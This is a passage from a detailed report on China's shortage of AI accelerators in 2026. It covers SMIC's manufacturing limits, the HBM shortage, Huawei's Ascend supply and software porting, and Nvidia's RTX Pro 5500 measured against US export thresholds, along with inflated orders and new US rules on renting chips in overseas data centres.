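Huawei and Cambricon design AI chips but need a foundry to make them. The most important foundry is SMIC. According to Zafar, SMIC and Shanghai's Hua Hong group meet most of China's demand for domestic chip manufacturing. SMIC was running at 98% capacity in November 2026, according to Ho. That figure probably covers all of SMIC's production, including simple chips for cars and household appliances, rather than just its advanced lines. But it means SMIC had little spare capacity anywhere.

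SMIC cannot easily expand its advanced production because of restrictions on equipment. A foundry makes a chip by projecting patterns of light onto a silicon wafer, and it needs light with a short wavelength to draw the finest patterns. The best machines use 13.5-nanometre extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines, and export controls prevent it from selling them to China. Chinese foundries use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the most advanced of which use 193-nanometre light.

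A foundry can make fairly advanced chips with DUV by splitting a fine pattern into two or more coarser ones and printing them one after another. Each extra exposure takes time on an expensive machine, so the factory finishes fewer wafers per month. The foundry also has to line up each pattern almost perfectly with the last. Each extra step can introduce defects, which lower the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work.

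AI chips are especially vulnerable to defects because they are large. In a common simple model, the yield is *e*^(−*AD*), where *A* is the chip's area and *D* is the average number of serious defects per unit of area. A chip of 6 square centimetres would have a yield of about 55% with 0.1 defects per square centimetre, and about 30% with 0.2. A phone chip of 1 square centimetre would still have a yield of about 82% at the higher defect rate. These defect rates are illustrative because SMIC does not publish its own. Chipmakers can salvage some faulty chips by switching off the damaged parts, but the resulting chips are less powerful.

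Yu Chengdong (Richard Yu), who leads Huawei's consumer business, met foreign journalists on 29 September. Asked how Huawei divided scarce manufacturing capacity between phones and AI chips, Yu said China's advanced semiconductor capacity still could not meet fast-growing demand and that Ascend chips needed some of that capacity too, according to 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). Huawei could still make enough chips for its planned phone shipments. Yu also acknowledged that Chinese production relied on DUV for now and that EUV equipment was still under development.

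Money is unlikely to solve this quickly. To increase output, a foundry needs more machines, engineers who can run them and time to lower the defect rate. American, Dutch and Japanese export controls restrict some of the other equipment it would need, and Chinese toolmakers are still developing replacements. This is why Beijing's September electronics plan put so much emphasis on the whole production chain.

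### The shortage of high-bandwidth memory

Even a working processor is of little use for large models without fast memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) provides this by stacking memory chips beside the processor and linking them to it through thousands of connections. It is difficult to make, and three foreign companies dominate production: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. The United States has restricted HBM exports to China since December 2024.

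This memory matters because its speed can limit how fast a chip produces answers. Huawei announced that the Ascend 950DT would have 144 gigabytes of memory, which the processor could read at 4,000 gigabytes per second. Reading all of it would take 0.036 seconds. If a model filled the memory and the chip had to read all of it to produce each word, the chip could write at most about 28 words per second for one user. Engineers partly get around this limit by answering many users' requests during the same pass through memory, and many newer models use only some of their numbers for each word. But slower memory would still reduce the number of answers a card could produce.

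The 950DT uses HiZQ 2.0, a type of HBM that Huawei developed itself. This could reduce Huawei's reliance on foreign suppliers, but it still has to produce the memory in large volumes. AsiaAI.FYI's *China's AI Chip Price Surge* (2026), a summary of a Taiwanese report, described Chinese chip companies increasingly relying on grey markets for advanced HBM, where they pay several times as much as international buyers. Grey-market purchases can add to supply, but chipmakers can't count on getting the same amount each month.

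A worldwide memory shortage is adding to the problem caused by export controls. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told investors in June that AI was increasing demand for memory, while the factories needed to expand supply took a long time to build. Micron expected the market to stay tight beyond 2027. Micron benefits when customers expect shortages, but the rise in Chinese accelerator prices is consistent with its forecast. Fortune had also identified the memory shortage as an obstacle to China's data-centre plans.

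HBM supply and advanced manufacturing capacity both limit how many AI cards Chinese companies can make. If Huawei obtained twice as many processors but no more HBM, it could not sell twice as many complete Ascend cards. A workstation card like the RTX Pro 5500 uses ordinary graphics memory and comes from a separate supply chain, so importing it adds computing power without taking HBM away from Huawei or Cambricon.

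### Chinese chips made abroad

About 1 million of the 3.5 million chips in the October estimate are Chinese designs made abroad. TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea are the most likely manufacturers, since few other foundries outside China can produce advanced processors in large volumes. Both have better equipment than SMIC, including EUV machines, so they can make more working chips from each wafer.

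American export rules also apply to many chips that foreign foundries make using American technology. Huawei cannot freely order advanced chips from TSMC, and other Chinese designers have to keep their products within performance limits or get permission. When a "domestic" chip is made in Taiwan or South Korea, a Chinese company designs it and earns the profit, but Washington can still interfere with its production. Chinese companies would both design and manufacture only about 2.5 million of the chips in the October estimate, and even these may contain foreign memory.

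### What Huawei said about its own supply

In September 2026 Xu Zhijun (Eric Xu), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the company was limiting sales abroad because it could hardly meet demand for AI chips within China. 정 (2026), in the Korean report *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보*, cited the statement and blamed the shortage on a lack of facilities and equipment for mass production. Shqipmedia's *Lufta e çipave IA/ Huawei kufizon shitjet jashtë Kinës, kërkesa tejkalon prodhimin* (2026) carried a similar quotation, in Albanian, that Huawei lacked the capacity to meet even Chinese demand.

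Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported the decision on 21 September, six days before the RTX Pro 5500 story. In October, Xu was still saying that Ascend was far from meeting domestic demand and that Huawei had no plans for a full expansion abroad, according to notes of a meeting with journalists that 虎嗅网 quoted. Xu's message to Huawei's suppliers was to work faster and make more.

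Xu's statement is more credible than an ordinary sales claim because it gave large Chinese customers, and the officials who regulate them, a reason to support more imports from Nvidia, Huawei's competitor. Still, companies sometimes exaggerate demand to make their products look desirable, and Huawei had other reasons to limit overseas sales. In 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Ascend chips could break American export rules, which made them a risky purchase for foreign customers.

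Huawei could not yet supply its newest products in the quantities customers wanted. The 950PR, intended mainly for inference, was on sale only in small volumes. Huawei was still testing systems based on the 950DT, intended mainly for training, and Xu expected large-scale deliveries around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Until then, buyers had to rely mostly on the older 910C. Huawei had installed more than 1,000 large 910C systems by mid-September.

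Huawei compensates for weaker individual chips by connecting many of them. Shilov described clusters of 15,488 chips joined by optical links, which carry data as light. For the coming Ascend 960 generation, Huawei says 5,500 new optical modules can replace 48,000 conventional ones and save more than 550 kilowatts. This should make large systems cheaper to run, but each one still needs thousands of chips. If a customer needs two or three Chinese chips to match one better foreign chip, this strategy uses up SMIC's limited output faster.

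### Moving from CUDA to a Chinese chip

Software reduces the usefulness of the Chinese chips that companies manage to buy. Most developers write AI programs in Python with a framework such as PyTorch. When a program multiplies two tables of numbers, the framework passes the job to a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on one kind of chip. Kernels for Nvidia chips use CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, and engineers have written and improved them since 2007. These kernels do not run on Huawei's chips, which have different internal designs and their own software.

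Moving a model from Nvidia to Ascend usually involves four kinds of work:

1. Engineers check whether Huawei provides a kernel for every operation in the model, and write any that are missing.
2. They change how the program divides work among chips, because the chips have different amounts of memory and different connections.
3. They run the same inputs on both systems and compare the results. Chips can round numbers slightly differently, and in training those differences can build up over many thousands of steps.
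4. They look for the slowest parts of the program and rewrite them to suit the new chip, then test whether the whole system stays stable under load.

The cost of switching from Nvidia to Chinese chips varies too much between projects to give a single figure. If a company runs a popular model for inference, Huawei or someone else may already have done most of the porting. An AI laboratory that has written its own CUDA kernels to get the most out of Nvidia chips may have to replace them all. Training is harder to move than inference, partly because a fault on one chip can interrupt thousands of others.

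Lost performance makes the shortage worse. Suppose two chips have the same theoretical speed, but software keeps one busy 40% of the time and the other only 30%. A company using the second chip would need a third more of them to do the same work. Better software could therefore ease the shortage without SMIC making more chips, but only by recovering capacity that poor software had wasted.

DeepSeek dropped plans to train its R2 model on Ascend chips in August 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply*, but on 30 September 2026 it published software that makes Ascend easier to use. One package, TileKernels, lets developers use the same Python commands on Nvidia and Ascend chips. Another, DeepGEMM-Ascend, keeps the commands of DeepSeek's existing library for multiplying tables of numbers and handles some of the differences between the chips for developers.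 Developers still have to tune performance and check stability, as 虎嗅网 pointed out. The software appeared three days after the story about the RTX Pro 5500, too late to have affected the ministry's plans.

Moonshot, another Chinese AI developer, said it trained its Kimi K3 model exclusively on Chinese chips, Zafar reported. If that is true, a skilled team can train a model on Chinese chips despite the software obstacle. But other companies may lack the engineers to do the same, or prefer to have them working on models.

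The obstacle is larger for companies that buy from several Chinese chipmakers, because each chipmaker has its own software. ByteDance's three largest suppliers are Huawei, Cambricon and Iluvatar, and code tuned for one company's chips may need more work to run well on another's. An Nvidia workstation card runs CUDA, so a company can often use its existing code even if the card is slow. China Money Network cited this as part of the reason Nvidia's weaker products remained popular even though Huawei's 910C was available.

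### Renting Nvidia chips abroad

Chinese companies can also use Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting servers in foreign data centres and running their programs there over the internet. American export rules still generally allowed this in September 2026, but Washington tightened them in November. Because the chips never enter China, they do not need Beijing's import approval.

Chinese companies had come to depend heavily on this arrangement. Sigrid Wang, an analyst at the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research, estimated that overseas data centres supplied roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to them. Before the November rules, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that the amount they could rent would reach the equivalent of about 1 million H100s by the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later.

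Together, the two estimates imply that the computing power inside China equals that of about 2.3 million H100s. If the 1 million H100 equivalents abroad are 30% of the total, the total is about 3.3 million. Yet about 4 million accelerators reached Chinese buyers in 2025, and Chinese chipmakers alone were expected to supply another 3.5 million in 2026. Even if no older chips were in use, these 7.5 million would each provide, on average, less than a third of an H100's computing power. The calculation is approximate because it combines separate estimates and assumes that buyers install every chip, but it shows how a fairly small number of powerful chips abroad could provide almost a third of the total.

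Tencent agreed to rent 100,000 processors in Southeast Asia from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance and Alibaba were seeking similar deals, according to China Money Network. The data centres offered recent Nvidia chips such as the B300, which is considerably more powerful than the H200. Even if Tencent's processors were only as fast as H200s, together they could perform more calculations per second than 600,000 H20s.

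Renting chips overseas helped most with training, because a company can train a model far from its users and bring the finished version home. It was less suitable for answering requests from people in China, because the answers would have to travel a long way and Chinese rules on sending personal data abroad make it risky to process users' conversations in a foreign data centre. Companies could serve overseas customers from Malaysia but needed chips inside China to run most of Doubao or Qwen. They therefore remained short of chips for answering requests, which was the main reason buyers wanted the RTX Pro 5500.

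It also gave the biggest companies an advantage. Start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax own fewer data centres, and Ho thought that if they lost access to foreign ones, they would have to rent computing power from their larger Chinese rivals. If Alibaba, one of those rivals, received more Nvidia cards, its cloud business could rent some to smaller AI developers, although Alibaba would decide how much of the new capacity to keep for its own models.

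## Why this card and not a more powerful Nvidia chip?

The RTX Pro 5500 was among the most powerful Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could hope to buy in large numbers. US export controls bar sales of the much faster B300 data-centre chip to China, and Washington reviews H200 exports case by case, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Beijing was also keeping most H200s off the mainland.

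In 2025, Chinese companies showed little interest in the RTX Pro 6000D, partly because they hoped Washington would allow more powerful chips, according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). That hope faded as the restrictions stayed in place and computing power remained scarce. *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (권, 2026) reports that Nvidia later discontinued the RTX Pro 6000D and that its price in China doubled. The RTX Pro 5500 performs similarly, so better hardware cannot explain why buyers, or Beijing, treated it so differently.

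### What is in the card?

Nvidia added the RTX Pro 5500 to its website in mid-September 2026, about two weeks before the story about the industry ministry. *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7* (Lilly, 2026) reports finding a product page but no press release.

The card uses Nvidia's GB202 processor, which is also used in the company's best gaming card, the GeForce RTX 5090. GB202 has 192 blocks of arithmetic units, and both cards have 170 of them switched on, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gaming takes a backseat as Nvidia overhauls the RTX 5090*. Those 170 blocks contain 21,760 general-purpose units, which Nvidia calls CUDA cores, and 680 tensor cores, which are built for multiplying tables of numbers and do most of the computation in an AI model.

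The main difference is the memory. The RTX Pro 5500 has 84GB of GDDR7, a fast type of graphics memory, while the gaming card has 32GB. The Pro 5500's memory also detects and corrects errors, which is useful in machines that run day and night. But its processor can read only 1,398 gigabytes per second from memory, 22% less than the gaming card's, according to TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration*.

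The card draws up to 600 watts and plugs into a standard PCIe 5.0 slot. ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила ускоритель RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Workstation Edition* (2026) noted that Nvidia intended it for rack-mounted workstations and that users can split it into two separate 42GB parts. A company could then run two small models on one card without either taking memory from the other.

Reuters' sources put the price for the large Chinese orders at about $11,400 per card. An American reseller listed the card at $17,999, and the RTX 5090 had launched at $1,999. TechRadar argued that an extra 52GB of memory could not explain such a large gap. Much of the gap is therefore probably profit. Chinese buyers were paying for one of the few cards Nvidia could sell them.

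### The American export test

The main American test dates from October 2023 and measures how much arithmetic a processor can do. The Commerce Department calls this total processing performance, or TPP:

*TPP* = 2 × *MacTOPS* × *bit length*

*MacTOPS* is the processor's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step is a multiplication followed by an addition, so the formula multiplies by 2 to count both operations. *Bit length* is the number of bits used to represent each number. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 8,000. Chips usually work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels out this advantage. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

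Nvidia's advertised speeds often assume that the chip can skip half the numbers in a table because they are zero, which doubles the apparent speed. The export test excludes this shortcut, so exporters have to halve those figures.

A chip designed or marketed for data centres generally needs a licence for China if its TPP is 4,800 or more. The H200 scores about 15,800. A data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also needs a licence if its performance density, the TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. Without this second test, a buyer could replace one restricted chip with several small, efficient ones. Some less dense data-centre chips are also controlled but are easier to export.

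The rules are looser for chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres. Those with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt, whatever their performance density. If the TPP is higher, the exporter may be able to notify the department in advance and ship unless the department demands a licence.

Nvidia needs this exemption for the RTX Pro 5500. The GB202 processor has an area of about 750 square millimetres, so a version with a TPP just under 4,800 would have a performance density of about 6.4. Nvidia would need a licence to sell that processor to China as a data-centre product, but not as a workstation card. The exemption depends on how Nvidia designs and markets the card, so on a plain reading it would still apply if ByteDance filled a data centre with these cards. The Commerce Department could still disagree, because Nvidia would be selling hundreds of thousands of workstation cards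 to companies that run data centres.

A separate limit applies to memory bandwidth. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia, in a letter rather than a public rule, that it needed licences for the H20 and for chips with comparable memory bandwidth or connections to other chips. Reuters later reported that the memory bandwidth threshold was 1.4 terabytes (1,400 gigabytes) per second.

### Does the card pass?

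The card's memory bandwidth appears to be 1,398 gigabytes per second, 2 below the limit. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because the RTX Pro 6000D had the same bandwidth and Nvidia seems to run the new card's memory more slowly than it could. Bandwidth depends partly on the width of the connection between processor and memory. One of Nvidia's partners lists this as 416 bits for the RTX Pro 5500, though Lilly suspected that this was a typing error for 448. If the memory ran as fast as the RTX 5090 gaming card's, the bandwidth would be about 1,460 gigabytes per second at 416 bits or 1,570 at 448, both over the limit.

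It is harder to tell whether the card passes the arithmetic test, because ServerNews's summary of the specifications doesn't include the tensor cores' arithmetic speed. That speed can be estimated from related products.

| Processor or card | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1,979 on 8-bit numbers | About 15,800 |
| RTX Pro 6000, the next workstation card up | 4,000 on 4-bit numbers, with the shortcut | About 8,000 |
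| GeForce RTX 5090 | 3,352 on 4-bit numbers, with the shortcut | About 6,700 |
| GeForce RTX 5090 D, a gaming card for China | 2,375 on 4-bit numbers, with the shortcut | About 4,750 |
| RTX Pro 5500 at full speed | Roughly 3,350 to 3,600, estimated from the two cards that share its processor | About 6,700 to 7,200 |

Based on Nvidia's speed figure for the RTX Pro 6000, the RTX Pro 5500 at full speed would exceed the limit of 4,800 by at least 40%, even as a workstation card. Nvidia has most likely slowed its tensor cores, as it did on the RTX 5090 D. That card has the same 21,760 CUDA cores as the ordinary RTX 5090 and runs games about as well, but its AI arithmetic is slow enough to stay below the limit. A similar restriction on the RTX Pro 5500 would fit Tom's Hardware's description of its performance as comparable to the RTX 5090's, at least for graphics. Nvidia could also have used the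 notification procedure.

Washington does not appear to have confirmed publicly that the card needs no licence. Reuters called it "export-compliant", and Tom's Hardware called it fully compliant with US restrictions, but neither cited a Commerce Department ruling. Tansun Technology, a smaller Chinese buyer listed in Shenzhen, told investors in October that foreign technology controls could delay or reduce its delivery. Companies often include such warnings as a precaution, but this one shows that at least one buyer did not regard US permission as settled.

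If the card needs no licence, Nvidia and its customers also avoid the H200's licence conditions and the need to ship it through the United States, which brought a tariff and raised fears of tampering.

### Running a large model on eight cards

The card has enough memory to be useful for inference. A model with 600 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 600GB. Eight RTX Pro 5500s have 672GB between them, so the model fits. Eight RTX 5090s have only 256GB.

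The company needs the spare memory for users' conversations. While a model writes an answer, it keeps a record of the text so far to avoid processing it all again for each new word. The size of this record depends on the model's design and the length of the conversation. If each record takes 1GB, the eight cards can handle 72 conversations at once. Eight H200s would have 528GB left over, enough for about seven times as many.

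Memory bandwidth again limits how quickly the answers appear. If engineers divide the model evenly and it uses all its parameters for every word, each card has to read its 75GB share to produce the next one:

75 ÷ 1,398 ≈ 0.054 seconds

A single user of the workstation cards would get at most about 19 words per second. An H200 could read the same share in 0.016 seconds, which would raise the limit to 64. The workstation cards can serve many users with each pass through the model, but they also have to read the users' records. With 72 conversations filling the memory, a pass would take 0.06 seconds, so the eight cards could write about 1,200 words per second in total, or 17 for each user. This is faster than most people read, but slow for an agent that has to write thousands of words of code before its next step.

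The limit is much looser for models that use only some of their parameters for each word. If a model used 40 billion of its 600 billion parameters, each card would read only about 5GB for a single request, which would take 0.0036 seconds. The connections between the cards would then become a bigger problem.

The cards have to exchange data because each holds only part of the model. A language model has dozens of layers, and each layer works on the results of the one before. If every card holds a slice of every layer, the cards have to combine their partial results before they can continue, typically twice per layer. A model with 60 layers would need 120 exchanges for each word. If each exchange took 25 millionths of a second, the exchanges would add 0.003 seconds per word and nearly halve the speed.

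Long inputs make this worse. Suppose an agent gives the model a 10,000-word record of its work. If the model represents each word with 7,000 numbers of two bytes each, one exchange involves 140 megabytes of results. With the usual method for combining results across eight cards, each card sends about 245 megabytes. A PCIe 5.0 slot can carry roughly 64 gigabytes per second in each direction, so 120 exchanges would take almost half a second. The arithmetic would take about 0.17 seconds if the cards ran at the highest speed allowed by the export test. The H200's dedicated connection, NVLink, is about seven times faster and could make the same exchanges in less than 0.07 seconds.

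Engineers can reduce the traffic by giving each card several complete layers. The eight cards then pass results along only seven times for each word. But they work on the word one after another, so each user waits longer even if the system as a whole serves many people. That delay matters less to a company that summarises documents overnight than to one that runs a coding agent.

These are upper limits based on simple assumptions, and real systems would be slower. They still show why a company might want thousands of these cards for chatbots and would prefer H200s if it could get them.

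### Comparison with the H200 and the Ascend 950PR

Huawei's Ascend 950PR is the closest Chinese equivalent, since Huawei also intends it mainly for inference. Huawei announced the chip in 2025 with 128GB of memory and 1,600 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. Later reports on the Atlas 350, a card that uses the chip, gave 112GB and 1,400 gigabytes per second. The table shows both sets of figures.

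| | RTX Pro 5500 | H200 | Ascend 950PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 84GB | 141GB | 112GB to 128GB |
| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 1,398 | 4,800 | 1,400 to 1,600 |
| Connection to other chips, both directions (GB per second) | About 128 | 900 | About 2,000 |
| Maximum power | 600 watts | 700 watts | About 600 watts, as reported for the Atlas 350 |
| Price | About $11,400 | $30,000 to $40,000, an outside estimate | Above 80,000 yuan (about $12,000) |
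| Price per GB per second of memory bandwidth | About $8 | $6 to $8 | $7 to $8 |

For inference limited by memory bandwidth, matching an H200's performance with Nvidia workstation cards costs about as much as buying the H200 and takes far more electricity. A company would need between three and four of the cards, drawing about 2,000 watts in total, to match the bandwidth of one 700-watt H200.

But few Chinese companies could buy an H200 at the estimated price. In October, mainland sellers wanted 6 million yuan for an eight-chip server, or about $110,000 per chip, including each chip's share of the server's cost. At that price, an H200 costs about $23 per gigabyte per second of memory bandwidth, almost three times as much as the RTX Pro 5500.

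The RTX Pro 5500 was reportedly priced at 85,000 to 90,000 yuan in China, close to the price of the Ascend 950PR. The RTX Pro 5500's price was slightly more than $11,400 at the exchange rate of the time, and China's 13% value-added tax would account for most of the difference.

The RTX Pro 5500 runs existing CUDA code, and the Ascend 950PR was still scarce. On price and specifications, though, the Ascend is the better buy for the 600-billion-parameter model. Six Ascend cards with 112GB each would have as much memory as eight RTX Pro 5500s, cost about 480,000 yuan instead of roughly 700,000, use less power and exchange results much faster.

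### Can linked cards train a model?

Early tests by ByteDance and other companies showed that linked RTX Pro 5500s could pretrain small models, although Nvidia did not design the card for large training clusters. The results became public in December 2026, so they were not part of the debate in September, but engineers could have predicted them from the card's specifications.

The card's memory limits how large such a model can easily be. During training, a chip has to store each parameter, the latest adjustment to it, and running averages of past adjustments, which make training more stable. A common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter in total, so one 84GB card can hold a model of at most about 5 billion parameters, and fewer in practice because the calculations also need space.

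The slow connections delay training less if the whole model fits on one card. Each card then trains its own copy of the model on different examples, and the cards share their adjustments at the end of each step. For a model with 3 billion parameters, each card would send about 12GB per step, which takes 0.2 seconds through a PCIe 5.0 slot. That delay is tolerable if the calculations take several seconds. Connections between servers can be even slower, so a cluster of thousands of cards would need an expensive network.

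A large model is much harder to train. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 600-billion-parameter model needs 9,600GB of memory, or at least 115 cards for a single copy. Those cards would have to exchange results while working through every example, as they do in inference, but they would exchange far more data and spend much of their time waiting for it.

Training on these cards also uses a lot of power. If Nvidia keeps the card just below the export limit, it would take 3.3 of them, drawing about 2,000 watts, to match the peak arithmetic speed of one H200, which draws 700. Even if the card were as fast as an RTX 5090, it would use about twice as much power as an H200 for the same arithmetic. These figures exclude cooling and lost time. A company might accept the extra power use for small experiments, or to keep its cards busy at night when fewer people use its chatbot. For a leading model, renting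 Nvidia's data-centre chips abroad would be far more practical, as long as Washington allowed it.

The tests are a bigger problem for the American rules than for Beijing's. The limit on performance density is meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips into a substitute for a powerful one, but it does not apply to workstation cards. The main remaining obstacles are slow connections and high power use, which a company short of chips may be willing to accept.

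### A card for the work Chinese chips do best

Chinese AI companies most urgently need to answer more requests from users inside China, and the RTX Pro 5500 helps them do that. But Chinese chips are also most usable for this work, known as inference, so the card competes with them more directly than Beijing intended with its July policy of importing H200s for training.

A more powerful chip, such as the H200, would have suited the July policy better in one respect, because it would have helped with the training that Chinese chips handle least well. But the H200 is also very good at inference, so officials would have to rely on buyers to use it only for the approved purpose. Nothing in the chip would prevent a company from running a chatbot on it once a training run had finished.

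The H200 would also threaten Chinese chipmakers for longer. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT should have nearly three times the memory bandwidth of the RTX Pro 5500, but still less than the H200. If Huawei can make enough of them, the RTX Pro 5500 will soon be the slower option, and customers will have a reason other than government pressure to switch. Officials have not given this as a reason for accepting the card, but it would make the card easier to reconcile with their plans to promote domestic chips than the H200.

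## What happened to the orders?

Chinese companies ordered far more RTX Pro 5500 cards than Nvidia planned to make. Their orders passed 6 million in October 2026 and 10 million by early December, but Nvidia did not plan to begin commercial deliveries until the first quarter of 2027. Meanwhile, a new US rule restricted the main alternative, which was renting Nvidia chips in other countries.

### Orders and supply by date

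Reuters published the first order totals on 20 October. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about half of the 6 million cards. Nvidia had warned customers and partners that it could not guarantee delivery. One source said partners might get only 5% to 10% of what they had requested, and another said Nvidia could make at most 3 million of the cards for the whole world in 2027.

According to 정, The Information reported on 2 December that Chinese orders had passed 10 million and that Nvidia planned to make 6 million cards over one to two years. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that only "some tens of thousands, or roughly 1%" of the cards would be delivered over the next few months, according to Tom's Hardware.

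| Date of report | Chinese orders | Expected supply | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 September | About 1 million under consideration at ByteDance | 500,000 cards a quarter for China | From late December 2026 |
| 20 October (Reuters) | More than 6 million | 5% to 10% of orders | Not stated |
| 20 October (Reuters) | | At most 3 million cards worldwide | 2027 |
| 4 November (Bloomberg) | About 6.4 million, working back from $70 billion at $11,000 each | Tens of thousands of cards, about 1% of orders | The next few months |
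| 2 December (The Information) | More than 10 million | Production of 6 million cards | One to two years |

### Which figures conflict?

Bloomberg's 1% and Reuters's 5% to 10% can both be right. Bloomberg's figure is 64,000 of 6.4 million cards and covers only the start of deliveries, a period that Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) put at four months, ending in early 2027. Reuters's range is 300,000 to 600,000 cards, which Nvidia could supply over a longer period.

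Reuters's range is harder to compare with the September plan because the range has no stated period. The planned 500,000 cards a quarter are about 8% of 6 million, so the range could describe one quarter's supply. But if it covers all of 2027, it conflicts with the plan, which would have brought China 2 million cards that year. In that case, China's planned supply for 2027 would have fallen by at least 70% within a month.

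The September start date has slipped. Stan reported that by October Nvidia was telling customers to expect only early samples in December. Shipping 500,000 cards a quarter from late December would have brought more than 300,000 to China by the end of February, about five times Bloomberg's figure.

The two production figures agree if Nvidia makes its 6 million cards over two years, or 3 million a year. If it makes them in one year, that is double the limit Reuters reported. Neither figure shows how many cards Nvidia has set aside for China, but even all 6 million would fill at most 60% of the orders.

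The order totals come from different dates, so they don't conflict. Orders still rose by a remarkable two thirds in six weeks, and some of that increase may not reflect a real need for more cards.

### Why buyers may order more than they need

Ten million cards at $11,000 each would cost about $110 billion, more than the $104 billion that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent together could spend on all capital projects in 2026. Other companies have placed orders too, and deliveries would run over several years, but the total is still hard to believe as a plan. At full power, the cards alone would draw 6 gigawatts, roughly the output of six large nuclear reactors.

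Buyers have a reason to exaggerate their orders when a supplier rations its products. Suppose two companies each need 100,000 cards, but Nvidia has only 100,000 to sell. It fills the same percentage of every order. If both companies order what they need, each gets 50,000. If one orders 300,000 instead, Nvidia can fill only 25% of the total, so that company gets 75,000 cards and the other gets 25,000. The second company then has a reason to order 300,000 as well. If it does, each gets 50,000 again, but total orders have tripled and the share Nvidia can fill has dropped from 50% to 17%.

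Supply-chain researchers call this shortage gaming. It isn't certain that Nvidia divides its cards this way, but it reportedly described likely deliveries to its partners as a percentage of their requests, which would encourage buyers to inflate those requests. A company can also place the same order with several distributors and cancel the rest when one of them delivers. If the reported totals add up distributors' requests, they count such an order several times.

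Over-ordering is risky only if the buyer has to pay for cards it doesn't want. The deposits and cancellation terms for these orders are not public. But spare cards would probably be easy to resell, since TechRadar found an American list price $6,600 above what the large Chinese buyers were due to pay. Companies also had reason to order before either government could change its mind.

The orders are therefore good evidence that Chinese companies want more cards than Nvidia can supply, but they don't reliably show how many cards the companies need. The low percentages are also unreliable, because Nvidia could fill 5% of inflated orders and still meet a much larger share of real demand.

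### Why Nvidia cannot simply make more

Nvidia relies on TSMC to make its processors and has more profitable uses for TSMC's capacity. According to Stan, two of Reuters's sources expected Nvidia to use much of that capacity from 2027 for Rubin, its next platform for large data centres. TSMC declined to comment.

A rough estimate of revenue per wafer shows why Nvidia would make that choice. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 70 of the 750-square-millimetre processors in the RTX Pro 5500. At $11,400 per card, a wafer with no defects would bring in about $800,000. The same wafer could hold about 63 H200 processors, which would bring in $1.9 million at $30,000 each. Nvidia also has to pay for the H200's high-bandwidth memory and more complicated packaging, but the difference in revenue would cover a lot of extra cost. Rubin is a newer product for the same kind of customer, so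 the incentive is probably similar.

On the same assumptions, 3 million cards need about 43,000 wafers and 10 million need about 143,000. Rubin uses a newer TSMC process than the workstation card, so Nvidia can't quickly switch a production line from one to the other. But TSMC can convert older lines to newer processes, and each conversion leaves less capacity for the workstation card.

Memory is probably a second limit, although the evidence is less direct. The card's 84GB would take 28 memory chips of 3GB each, so 3 million cards would need 84 million chips. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make this graphics memory as well as high-bandwidth memory, and during a worldwide shortage they can favour whichever earns them more.

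Nvidia also has commercial reasons to be careful, after hundreds of thousands of its H200s piled up in Hong Kong. The RTX Pro 5500 is less risky because Nvidia can sell it to workstation users elsewhere, though probably not in the millions. If Nvidia suspects its customers of over-ordering, it would be unwise to plan production around their orders.

### The US rule on overseas data centres

American rules already required a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, confirmed this in guidance in May. But a foreign data-centre owner could buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese company, as in Tencent's deal with Oracle.

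Renting had become harder even before Washington changed the rules. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that Nvidia's partners faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers. Black-market prices for a rack of B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million.

The new rule took effect on 19 November. The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence in four situations:

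- A company exports advanced AI chips, or moves them within a country, knowing that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
- A data centre starts providing that much computing power to such a company after the chips have arrived.
- A data centre was already doing so before the rule came out and wants to continue. It has 90 days to obtain a licence, which means until 17 February 2027.
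- A company sends advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

Officials will conduct case-by-case reviews of applications to serve Chinese customers. Because the test is based on the customer's ultimate parent company, a Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

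"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure Washington uses for individual chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones that share work. An operator therefore can't avoid it by spreading a customer's chips over connected buildings.

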